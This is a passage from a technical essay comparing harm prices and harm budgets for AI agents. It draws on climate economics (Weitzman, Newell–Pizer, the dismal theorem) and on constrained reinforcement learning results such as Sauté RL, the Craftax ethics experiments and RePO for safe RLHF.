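An agent's harm signal is also a precursor, as when a collision count stands in for injuries, or a count of automated requests stands in for patients who can't book. Suppose the robot's cliff is at 5 actual units of harm, but on half of days its sensor misses one collision in five, so that 5 actual units register as 4. The best budget on recorded harm is then 4, and the robot stops too early whenever the sensor works. Under a price, the robot is charged for only four-fifths of its harm on the days when the sensor misses collisions, so the safe price rises from 8 to 10. Average welfare falls to 34.75 under the budget and 21.75 under the safe price, so the budget's lead grows from 11.25 to 13.

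Pizer's second reason is therefore weak when the designer knows roughly how the signal relates to damage, but strong when that relation is very uncertain. The threshold could then be almost anywhere on the scale of recorded harm, as in the last rows of the earlier table.

Designers of agents can sometimes limit the quantity that triggers the damage, whereas climate regulators cannot cap temperature directly. The operator of the clinic's server knows its capacity from load tests and can report the current load to the agent. A budget on that load is very close to a budget on the damage itself. Many engineered systems have tested limits like this, such as the weight a bridge can bear.

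Social thresholds are harder to locate. An agent that posts fake reviews may do moderate damage until readers stop trusting the site altogether, and nobody can say in advance how many reviews that takes. A budget therefore doesn't ensure that the site will survive. It does keep the agent from trying higher levels of harm, which is an advantage as long as the number of fake reviews needed to destroy readers' trust stays roughly the same.

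### Harm that accumulates

Fake reviews also differ from collisions in the square because they stay on the site. The damage they do this month depends on the total so far, which economists call a stock. A leaked home address is a more extreme case, since nobody can take it back. Newell and Pizer extended Weitzman's comparison to harm of this kind. Suppose a share δ of the stock disappears in each period and i is the discount rate, the rate at which the designer gives less weight to later losses. If s in one period tells nothing about s in the next, and damage doesn't otherwise grow over time, the advantage of a price becomes

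Δ = σ²(c − eF)/(2c²), where F = (1 + i)/(1 + i − (1 − δ)²).

The new factor F adds up the future damage from this period's variation in harm. If all the harm disappears immediately, F is 1 and the formula reduces to Weitzman's. If none of it ever disappears and the discount rate is 5%, F is 21, so the slope of marginal damage counts 21 times as much.

In the original running example, c is 1 and e is 0.5, so a price is better than a budget only if F is below 2. With a discount rate of 5%, F is about 1.3 if half the harm fades each period and about 2.6 if a fifth fades. More persistent harm can therefore reverse the result even if nothing else about the robot changes, as long as the robot still does some harm under both instruments.

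Newell and Pizer nevertheless favor a carbon tax, because one year's emissions barely change the existing stock and e stays tiny even after multiplication by F. They also show that a price is generally better whenever the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%, unless the stock is less than twenty times the annual flow. An agent that has just begun to post fake reviews starts with no stock, and its first month of posts may make up all the fake reviews on the site. The argument for a tax that relies on a large existing stock therefore doesn't apply to this agent.

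Even for carbon, Parsons and Taschini (2011) object in *Stocks & Shocks* that the argument works only if changes in the cost of cutting emissions are temporary. They start with a fixed total of emissions spread over many periods. The cheapest response to a temporary change in cost is then to let emissions vary while their price stays almost constant, whereas the cheapest response to a permanent change is to keep emissions as planned and let only the price change.

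Suppose the robot's designer wants harm to total 40 units over ten days, and s is 0 apart from the shock. If s is +3 on the first day only, the operator does best with 6.7 units that day and 3.7 on each of the others. The marginal gain is then 6.3 every day, so a fixed price of 6.3 produces exactly this plan. If s rises to +3 and stays there, moving harm to another day brings no benefit, and the best plan is 4 units every day. A daily budget of 4 produces this plan, but a price would have to be 9 to do the same. If the price had stayed at 6, the robot would do 7 units a day and pass 40 in total on the sixth day.

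Parsons and Taschini point out that a cap handles both cases if firms can save permits for later or borrow future ones. For an agent, the equivalent is a budget on the running total, with one multiplier for all ten days, instead of a new budget each day. The multiplier has to change when conditions change permanently. It may also have to rise steadily if the designer discounts the future. Olijslagers and colleagues find that when the only aim is to stay under a temperature cap, the carbon price should rise at the risk-adjusted interest rate.

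Parsons and Taschini reach a similar conclusion using a damage curve instead of a fixed total, because a permanent shock to costs also shifts marginal damage. The choice between taxes and quotas again depends on slopes that someone has to measure, and knowing that harm accumulates is no longer enough to decide it. Earlier models missed this effect. Karp and Hoel (1998), in *Taxes Versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, found that taxes are more likely to outperform quotas the more sharply costs curve relative to damage. But Karp and Traeger note that the later version of that work assumed shocks were unrelated across periods, which rules the effect out.

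Karp and Traeger estimate how much the effect matters for carbon dioxide. Firms adopt an invention gradually, so its first effect on costs is small compared with its eventual effect on emissions. In their baseline, a tax is better than a cap only if firms adopt more than about 30% of an invention within the five years between policy revisions. They had earlier used patent data to estimate the actual share at about 30%, so neither policy is clearly better in the baseline. If damage curves more sharply, the tax is better only if the share is above 80%. If the climate also responds more strongly, or if the regulator gives more weight to the future, the cap is better at any share. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021) extend the analysis to two economies that share one stock of pollution and also find that gradual adoption generally favors caps.

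A software upgrade that makes an agent better at profitable harm is much closer to a permanent shock than to a busy day. If the upgrade makes the agent's fake reviews more convincing, the agent will post more of them in every later month under a fixed price. The stock of fake reviews will then be larger, and if marginal damage rises with the stock, each review posted today will do more damage too. That favors a budget, even if marginal damage looks flat over any single month. The argument fails if marginal damage doesn't depend on the stock. This may be true of leaked addresses, since each leak injures a different person, who is no worse off because other people's addresses leaked too.

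## When the odds or the size of damage are unknown

In the running example, the designer doesn't know s but does know that it is +3 or −3 with equal chance. Economists call this risk. A designer who has never seen the agent in its new surroundings may not know the odds, and so can't work out an average. Economists call this severe uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern complained to The Intercept that standard climate models ignore this kind of uncertainty, even though nobody can act as if the probabilities of extreme events were known.

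A common rule for such cases starts with a set of probability distributions that all fit the evidence. The designer finds each policy's worst average result across the set, then chooses the policy for which that result is best. If the set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary comparison of averages. The designer compares policies only by their worst single outcome when the set contains every distribution over some range.

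Suppose the designer knows that s is either +3 or −3 but doesn't know the odds. A budget of 2 guarantees total welfare of at least 3, and no other budget guarantees more. A price of 5 also guarantees at least 3, and it yields 24 when s is +3, compared with 15 under the budget. Caution about s is therefore not enough reason to prefer a budget, and any case for one depends on other things the designer doesn't know.

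### Unknown slopes

One such gap is how strongly the agent responds to a price. Weitzman took this up in a footnote to his 1974 paper, to support his judgement that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities. He kept the odds known but let the response vary around its average. If δ² is the variance of the response, measured relative to its average, the advantage of a price becomes

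Δ = σ²/(2c) − eσ²(1 + δ²)/(2c²).

The operator's gain, the first term, is unchanged, but outsiders' extra damage is 1 + δ² times as large. Suppose the robot's response is either two-thirds or four-thirds of its average, with equal chance. Under a price of 6, harm is then 2 or 6 when the response is weak and 0 or 8 when it is strong. A strong response adds more damage than a weak one removes, so average extra damage rises from 2.25 to 2.5. The price's advantage therefore falls from 2.25 to 2. If the shocks to s are small, the advantage disappears once the standard deviation of the response equals its average.

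Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, also treats the odds as unknown. In his model, the regulator knows only upper and lower bounds on the cost of avoiding harm and on how steeply that cost rises. Hill judges each policy by its worst expected total of avoidance cost and damage. By this measure, the best quantity limit never does worse than the best price, and it does strictly better if all the regulator knows about the slope is that it is positive.

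This result depends on uncertainty about the slope of the cost of avoiding harm. It holds whether the regulator knows the damage curve exactly or hardly at all, but the steepness of that curve helps determine when the limit is strictly better.

In the robot example, suppose harm h is at most 10. The designer knows that the marginal gain from harm never exceeds 10 − h and falls as harm rises, but doesn't know how fast it falls. Damage is 4h + h²/4, as before. Under a budget of 4, the operator gives up at most 18 and outsiders lose at most 20, for a total of at most 38.

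A price of 6 also leads to a total cost of 38 if the marginal gain is exactly 10 − h. But the marginal gain might follow that line only until harm is down to about 4, and then stay just below 6. Avoiding each remaining unit of harm would then be slightly cheaper than paying for it, so the robot would avoid them all. Avoiding those last four units would cost the operator nearly 24 but save outsiders only 20, raising the total cost to nearly 42. A price of 5.2 has the lowest worst-case total cost of any price, about 38.5.

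The budget's guaranteed advantage over the best price is therefore only about 0.5. A price of 6 keeps harm at or below 4 for every curve the designer considers possible, so outsiders are never worse off than under the budget, even in the bad case for the price. In this example, Hill's result gives the operator a reason to want a budget, but it gives outsiders no reason to ask for one unless the designer is also unsure how high the marginal gain can go.

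Hill also covers cases where the designer knows some of the odds. Under simplifying assumptions, whether a budget or a price is better depends on how much of the variation in harm under a price the designer can put odds on. If the slopes are those of the running example and there is no known lower limit on how steeply the marginal gain falls, the budget is better when the range of average harm that the designer can't put odds on is wider than the standard deviation of harm.

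For carbon, Hill argues that nobody has established the slope of the cost curve. He wrote to 14 of the relevant chapter's 16 lead authors in the latest report from the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. Five replied, and several warned against drawing strong conclusions about the curve from the chapter's data. An agent's designer can estimate the slope by testing different budgets, at least in a simulator. If the multiplier settles at 6 under a budget of 4 and at 5 under a budget of 5, the slope between them is 1. By Hill's condition, the budget is sure to be strictly better in the robot example only if the designer can't rule out a slope below one-third. Tests like this could rule that out, but the result would hold only until the agent or its surroundings changed.

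### Not knowing which uses are dangerous

A designer may know how much harm an action does on average but not whose actions do it. Kang studies a regulator that knows the average harm per unit of a product but not whether heavy or light users do more harm per unit. The regulator also knows from people's purchases how strongly they want the product. It can use any schedule of charges, including one whose rate changes with the quantity, and it judges each schedule by the worst pattern of harm that fits the known average.

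Under any schedule, people who want the product more use at least as much as others do, so the worst pattern is one in which the heaviest users do all the harm. Harm per person then equals the average harm per unit times the largest amount anyone uses. Lowering that largest amount reduces harm per person, but making light users cut back doesn't. The best schedule is therefore a ceiling with no charge below it.

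Suppose a company offers an agent to many customers, and each automated action costs outsiders 2 on average. Half the customers would take 4 actions a day and half would take 8. Each action is worth 1 less to the customer than the one before, until the next is worth nothing. The table shows total welfare per customer under a charge of 2 per action and under a ceiling of 4 actions.

| Who does the harm | Charge of 2 | Ceiling of 4 |
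|---|---|---|
| Heavy users only | 6 | 8 |
| All users equally | 10 | 8 |
| Light users only | 14 | 8 |

With the ceiling, every customer takes 4 actions, so outsiders lose 8 per customer no matter who does the harm. With the charge, they lose 12, 8 or 4. No other schedule guarantees total welfare above 8.

A uniform charge becomes the best schedule if the designer knows that heavier users do less harm per action, as they might if they are large firms that check the agent's work. The worst case is then that all users do equal harm per action, for which a charge of 2 is right. If heavier users do more harm per action, as bulk senders of unwanted messages might, the ceiling remains best. Kang's evidence that harm can be concentrated among heavy users includes the finding that 8% of American drinkers consume 51% of the drinks.

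To use Kang's average for agents, the designer needs data on individual customers, because the average counts each customer once, whereas dividing total damage by total actions gives heavy users more weight. Enough of this data would also show which customers are dangerous. Customers may also open several accounts, which gets around a per-account ceiling but not a per-action charge.

Kang applies the same reasoning to Weitzman's problem when marginal damage is constant, the case in which Weitzman recommended a price. Suppose each unit of the robot's harm costs outsiders 6 on average, s is again equally likely to be +3 or −3, and the designer doesn't know how damage is related to s. If they are unrelated, a price of 6 gives average welfare of 12.5, and a budget of 4 gives 8. If each unit costs outsiders 12 when s is +3 and nothing when s is −3, the budget still gives 8, but the price gives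 −5.5. The most that any fixed price can guarantee is 0.25. A designer who fears that an agent's gains and damage will grow together, but doesn't know by how much, therefore has a strong reason to use a budget.

### Objections to worst-case rules

These results depend on judging a policy by its worst case, however unlikely. A designer who thought the three patterns in the customer table equally likely would choose the charge, which averages 10, over the ceiling. Kang acknowledges the "limited normative scope" of applying the rule to Weitzman's problem, since it shows only how a regulator with little information should act to get the best guarantee. Hill finds that permits usually beat taxes if the regulator is averse enough to uncertainty, but that neither is systematically better without that aversion.

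The recommended budget also depends on which cases the designer considers possible. In the example at the start of this section, a budget of 2 gives the best guarantee. If the designer adds s = −6 to the list, the recommended budget drops to zero, even if nobody has ever observed such a value.

The best choice also depends on what the designer counts. Hill adds the operator's lost return to the damage, instead of subtracting damage from the return. The two methods always give the same answer when a designer compares averages, but they can give different answers for worst cases. With s at +3 or −3, a budget of 6 minimizes the largest combined loss, because the worst case under Hill's method is the one where avoiding harm reduces the operator's return most. Outsiders lose 33 under a budget of 6 and 9 under a budget of 2, so the choice of method matters more to them than the choice between a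 price and a budget.

Strict Bayesians raise the more basic objection that a rational person should assign personal probabilities even without good evidence. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, describes this dispute and notes that Bayesians must then find a way to express complete ignorance as a probability distribution. But even if they assign probabilities, the average damage those probabilities imply may be infinite, which would leave no usable price.

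### When average damage is infinite

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that limited experience of disasters produces such tails. Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. Any finite amount of data leaves some chance that the curve is very wide. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with much fatter tails than a bell curve of known width.

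People also value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less. In Weitzman's model, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its scale, while the value of an extra unit of consumption during the disaster rises exponentially, so the product of the two grows without limit. People today should then be willing to give up an infinite amount of consumption, per unit gained, for a small but certain increase in future consumption. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

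*Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) restates the theorem in terms of the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more ton. The theorem implies that the expected social cost has no finite value. On the best path of emissions, the Pigouvian tax equals this cost, so no finite tax can be right.

To illustrate the problem, suppose one unit of harm does damage greater than x with probability 1/x^α, for every x above 1. Here α is the tail index, and a lower α means a fatter tail. The table gives the average damage per unit, with and without an assumed maximum.

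| Tail index α | Maximum of 10,000 | Maximum of 1,000,000 | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 10.2 | 14.8 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 199 | 1,999 | infinite |

A designer can always get a finite price by assuming a maximum amount of damage, but in the last row that assumption almost entirely determines the price. Weitzman makes the same point about his own model, which he keeps finite by setting a minimum level of consumption based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its destruction. With plausible figures, an analysis has to include losses of 99% of consumption, or 99.9% if society values its survival ten times as highly.

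He adds that people who maximize expected utility are already very averse to poorly understood catastrophes, so a separate rule for unknown odds may be unnecessary. This argument applies only when losses could reach nearly everything people have. A delivery robot in one square can't do that much damage, but an agent able to release self-copying software might.

### Replies to the dismal theorem

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty. Millner examines more specific criticisms, one of which is that an infinite value for the first unit of protection doesn't mean society should spend everything on protection. If people can move consumption to the future with certainty, the value of moving another unit becomes finite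 once they have moved some, and they should stop well short of giving up everything.

Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that any climate policy can provide such certainty. Suppose the probability density of warming falls as the power g of temperature, damage grows as the power γ, and η measures aversion to risk. Expected welfare is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

When g and γ are both 2, expected losses are finite only if η is below 1.5, but Weitzman sets η at 2. With Weitzman's steeper damage curve, for which γ is about 6.7, η must be below 1.15. A policy can therefore leave expected losses infinite unless it also makes the tail thinner.

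Another criticism is that physics limits how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner replies that people could lose everything at some finite temperature, and any chance of reaching it brings the problem back if they are sufficiently averse to risk. He finds the objection to the utility function more convincing. Other reasonable utility functions give finite answers even with fat tails, but someone then has to decide, without help from the theorem, how bad a catastrophe is. Weitzman (2011) told critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

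The evidence for the theorem is mixed. Anthoff and Tol ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each and estimated the tail index of the social cost of carbon. The index was well above 2 in DICE and PAGE, so the average is finite in those models, but it fell below 1 in FUND when they gave the future enough weight. They also analysed 2,786 published estimates and could not reject the theorem. The thin tail in PAGE is weak evidence against the theorem, because the modellers gave every uncertain input a maximum and a minimum.

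### What a budget can and cannot avoid

The designer faces the same problem when choosing a budget b, even though the agent can follow the budget without an estimate of marginal damage. If each unit of harm has infinite expected damage, any budget above zero does too, so the budget that maximizes total welfare is zero. An infinite price and a zero budget both mean switching the agent off or limiting it to harmless tasks.

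A designer who wants the agent to work must then choose the budget by some standard other than average damage, such as a limit on the chance of a very large loss. Suppose the designer accepts at most a 1% chance that damage exceeds 1,000, and a single draw from the distribution above sets the damage per unit of harm. The largest acceptable budget is 100 if the tail index is 2, 10 if it is 1, and 0.1 if it is 0.5. These budgets are all finite, but the largest is 1,000 times the smallest, and the designer can hardly estimate the tail index. Someone also has to justify the 1% limit and the 1,000 threshold to the people who bear the risk.

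As with a known cliff, a price could meet the same standard only if the designer also knew how large s can get. This matters most in a case that Millner's condition allows, where the tail is thin enough to keep expected damage finite at low levels of harm but too fat above some level. Suppose the robot's expected damage is finite up to h = 2 and infinite beyond it. A budget of 2 keeps expected damage finite. If s follows a bell curve, every finite price lets harm exceed 2 on some days, which makes the overall average infinite even if those days are rare. The budget works only if the designer knows the level above which expected damage becomes infinite.

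## What a harm budget guarantees: the average or every episode

Lagrangian training usually limits only the average harm, so a robot with a budget of 4 can do 8 units of harm on one delivery if it does none on another. Most of the examples so far assumed instead that it does 4 units every time. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) points out that the best policy under an average limit can combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. Stricter budgets protect outsiders better, but they are harder to enforce, and in some environments no useful agent can meet them.

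### Four strengths of budget

Let X be the total harm in one episode and b the budget. An expected budget requires

E[X] ≤ b.

A tail-average budget applies the limit to the worst episodes. If ε is the share of episodes that counts as the worst, such as a tenth, it requires

CVaR(X) ≤ b, where CVaR(X) = the minimum over v of v + E[max(X − v, 0)]/ε.

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, and it equals the average harm in that worst share of episodes. A chance constraint limits how often harm exceeds the budget:

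P(X > b) ≤ ε.

The strictest version is a per-episode budget, which must hold with certainty:

P(X ≤ b) = 1.

An agent that meets a per-episode budget also meets a tail-average budget of the same size, which in turn guarantees that it meets the expected budget and the chance constraint. An agent can meet the expected budget without meeting the chance constraint, or the reverse.

The table below applies a budget of 4 to four invented patterns of harm, using ε = 0.1 and the running example's damage curve, 4h + h²/4.

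| Harm in an episode | Average harm | Average in worst tenth | Chance of exceeding 4 | Average damage | Budgets met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 | All four |
| Usually 3, but 5 in 5% of episodes | 3.1 | 4 | 5% | 14.9 | Expected, tail-average, chance |
| Usually 0, but 100 in 4% of episodes | 4 | 40 | 4% | 116 | Expected, chance |
| Usually 0, but 10 in 40% of episodes | 4 | 10 | 40% | 26 | Expected |

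Three of the patterns have the same average harm, but their average damage ranges from 20 to 116 because marginal damage rises with harm.

### What an individual outsider can count on

An expected budget of 4 gives a weak guarantee to a pedestrian who crosses the square once, during one delivery. Because harm can't be negative, at most one delivery in ten can do 40 units or more. A tail-average budget of 4 on the worst tenth of deliveries lowers that limit to one in a hundred. Under a chance constraint, at most one delivery in ten exceeds 4 units, but those deliveries may do any amount of harm. A per-episode budget limits every delivery to 4 units, though she could suffer all 4 herself.

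A small chance of exceeding the budget adds up for someone who is there every day. If each delivery independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget, a street vendor who is present for 250 deliveries has a 92% chance of seeing at least one that does.

These frequencies also describe all deliveries together, and the bad ones may be concentrated in one place. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in a simulated double pendulum. Two standard methods for average limits produced policies that favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The policies met the limit on average, but harm varied widely between episodes. If a delivery robot did the same with neighborhoods, residents of one could face 10 units of harm in every delivery while residents of another faced none. A per-episode budget rules this out without a separate limit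 for each neighborhood.

### The Craftax experiment

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether the training method affects how harm is spread across episodes. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights in randomly generated worlds. They defined three dilemmas, each meant to make a harmful act profitable:

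- In No Killing, a violation is killing a harmless cow, bat or snail for food. The agent can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, every unit of wood harvested beyond 8 per episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, a violation is killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away.

They compared four training methods. One subtracts a fixed penalty of 10 per violation, and in some versions also ends the episode at the first or fourth violation. Another gives violations a constant weight in the reward, and they tried five weights. The Lagrangian method adjusts a multiplier to meet an average budget of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode.

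The remaining method scores each episode as a whole. The score includes almost all of the game return if violations stay within a set tolerance and almost none of it if they exceed it, minus a small penalty for each violation. With a tolerance of one violation, an episode with a return of 34 scores about 33 with one violation and about −2 with two. Good scores in other episodes can't make up for that loss. The agent also observes its running totals, which show when it has used up its tolerance.

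The 183 training runs, including variants and controls, each lasted a billion game steps. Every trained agent then played in the same evaluation environment, which had no penalties or forced endings and counted every violation. This gave about 2,400 episodes per setting, pooled over three training runs.

Average results could not distinguish the four methods. In No Killing, an agent trained without any limit had a return of 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Each method could almost eliminate the killing, but doing so lowered the return by 5 to 6 points. Between these extremes, all four followed the same trade-off between average return and average violations. Singh and colleagues expected this, since a policy that limits violations in every episode can't beat the best possible trade-off between averages.

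The methods differed in their worst episodes. The table compares agents with similar returns in No Killing.

| Training method | Return | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode objective, tolerance of one | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
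| Constant weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The contrast with the constant weight is weaker than it looks. Singh and colleagues say the comparison favors the constant weight because its return was higher, but it also had nearly twice as many violations per step. Much of its worse tail therefore reflects more harm overall. A heavier weight, with a return of 32.9, lowered the average in the worst tenth to 1.18.

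The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison, because its return and violation rate almost match the per-episode agent's. The difference is small: the Lagrangian agent commits more than one violation in 13 episodes per thousand, and the per-episode agent in 4. The Lagrangian agent also had an average budget of half a violation, and its training did not limit it to one violation per episode.

A control experiment gave the constant-weight agent the same running totals to observe, and its worst episodes hardly improved. Singh and colleagues conclude that the objective makes the difference, though the control was not an exact match because its return was only 32.5. When they raised the tolerance from one violation to two and then four, the return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 and then 33.2, while the average in the worst tenth of episodes rose to 1.50 and then 2.10.

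The gap was larger in Sustainability, where the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations under the per-episode objective and 3.73 under the Lagrangian. Under the per-episode objective, 10% of episodes had more than one violation, compared with 55% under the Lagrangian. But the penalty for a violation nearly equaled the gain from it, so the per-episode agent had little reason to commit the violations it was allowed, and one training run collapsed. The per-episode agent's figures of 1.14 and 10% are also compatible only if its training runs behaved very differently, because if a tenth of all episodes have at least two violations, the worst tenth must average at least two. Proportional Force was uninformative because even the unrestricted agent almost never attacked from a distance. The evidence therefore comes mainly from one dilemma in one game, with three training runs per setting.

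It is also unclear how much the per-episode objective helped the creatures. Its agent still killed at least one creature in about half of episodes, and about as many in total as the Lagrangian agent. Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. That is true, but if each creature's loss is separate, two deaths in one episode are no worse than one death in each of two, so the average is a reasonable measure of total damage. A per-episode limit matters more when damage rises faster than harm, as with an overloaded server, or when the same outsiders would suffer most of the bad episodes.

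### Safety compensation in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. A 2023 method called Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harmfulness separately. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the method then maximizes helpfulness while using an adjustable multiplier to keep average harmfulness within a limit.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use two prompts to show the weakness of a limit on average harm. The response to the first has a harm score of −10 and the response to the second scores 5, where any score above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. They call this safety compensation.

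Averaging is a bigger problem here than in the robot example because scores can be negative. A delivery without collisions has a harm of 0, but an especially harmless response scores below 0. A response that scores −10 could offset two unsafe responses that score 5 each, although it doesn't help anyone they harm.

To fix this, they replace each score C with max(C, 0), which they call rectifying it. The two scores become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the model no longer meets the limit. Rectified scores can't be negative, so their average meets a limit of 0 only if every response has a rectified score of 0.

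The resulting method, RePO, trains on helpfulness alone when a response is safe. When a response is unsafe, RePO also subtracts a penalty proportional to the harm score. The penalty weight rises as long as the model produces unsafe responses, up to a ceiling, and never falls. Peng and colleagues note that this weight isn't a Lagrange multiplier, because the usual theory requires a policy that stays strictly below the limit. Here the limit is zero rectified harm, and no policy can go below zero. Once the weight reaches its ceiling, it acts as a fixed price on unsafe responses.

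The experiments used two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and compared the method with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other without reinforcement learning. The model that scored harm during training also scored the results, and GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts.

| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average harm score | Safe responses, harm model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
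|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before training | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
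| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, Alpaca's average score was far below the limit of 0, yet more than 9% of its responses were unsafe. RePO cut that to about 4% and made the model more helpful. On Llama, RePO also lowered the average score much more than Safe RLHF did, so part of its advantage there may come from penalizing harm more heavily in general.

Another of their experiments isolates compensation better. They started from a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make the model safer, but training with rectified scores reduced the number of unsafe responses.

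GPT-4 still judged 28% of Alpaca's responses and 31% of Llama's to be unsafe after training with RePO. A strict limit in the training objective doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet it, so the safety of third parties depends on how the model actually behaves.

Later methods tighten different parts of the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF can't formally guarantee even its average limit, and proposes a method that meets such a limit with high probability. Some responses can still be unsafe even when the average meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own proposed method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against harm while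 the model generates text.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses harm during training. A method that ends with a safe policy may run unsafe ones before then, including slightly altered policies that it tries only to see which changes help. The paper requires all the policies run during training to meet the limits. This matters when people read the responses during training. However, a policy that meets an average limit can still give some of them unsafe responses.

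### Giving the agent its remaining budget

To keep within a limit in every episode, an agent generally has to know how much of the budget it has used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues illustrate this in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) with two routes through a hazardous area that cross in the middle. Each route is within the budget, but switching from one to the other at the crossing can exceed it. A robot that observes only its location can't tell which route it took to the crossing, so it doesn't know how much of the budget it has used.

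Sauté RL, the method in the earlier paper by Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. Without discounting, z starts at b and falls by the measured harm at each step:

z₁ = b, and zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

The agent receives its usual reward while the remaining budget z is at least 0 and an infinite penalty once z is negative. Harm can't be undone within an episode, so the total stays within b exactly when z never drops below 0. Because the constraint is now part of the reward, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent.

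*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of the difference between limiting damage in every episode and limiting it on average. At each step, an agent can either gain 1 unit of reward and do 1 unit of damage, or end the episode. If the budget is 5 units of damage in every episode, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then ends the episode. If the limit is an average of 5 and the agent has no memory of past damage, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage per episode, but the policy without memory does more than 5 units of damage in 33% of episodes and more than 10 in 13%.

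A computer can't train on an infinite penalty, so Sauté RL uses a large finite one. That turns the budget back into a price, this time on exceeding it. Suppose a shortcut is worth 6 to the operator and has a 1% chance of taking the robot over budget. If the robot receives a single penalty of 200 for going over, the expected penalty is only 2, so it takes the shortcut. The penalty would have to exceed 600 to stop it.

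A higher penalty may not prevent violations, however. In the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more of them, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training. On a simpler pendulum task, every test episode stayed within budget. With about 500 test episodes per method, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.6%, even if the episodes were independent. In the more complex Safety Gym environments, a few episodes exceeded the budget. A tail-average limit also left a significant number of violations in Sootla and colleagues' tests. The theorem behind Sauté RL guarantees a limit only for the exact solution with an infinite penalty, whereas a trained neural network approximates the solution with a finite penalty.

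If the policy observes its remaining budget, a designer can also change the budget without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on random budgets between 5 and 100, then tested it at chosen values. Moghimi and Ávila Pires did something similar with a simulated car and measured how much return each increase in the budget brought. That measurement is a direct estimate of the shadow price.

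The agent is penalized only for harm above the budget in each episode, so it can't use a harmless episode to offset a harmful one. Its harm above the budget averaged almost zero, and its return was only slightly lower than that of a version with a limit on average harm. That version kept its average harm just below the budget but in some episodes did more than twice that much.

None of this makes training safe. In their second paper, Sootla and colleagues start with a strict budget and loosen it as the agent learns. This reduced violations during training in their experiments, but they consider it nearly impossible to avoid violations entirely when the agent must learn by trial and error what is dangerous.

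### Why strict limits are hard to optimize

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a limit that must hold at every step:

P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ b for every step k) = 1.

When harm can't be negative, this is the same as a per-episode budget. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The problem is hard even when the agent only has to choose which risky shortcuts to take from a fixed list.

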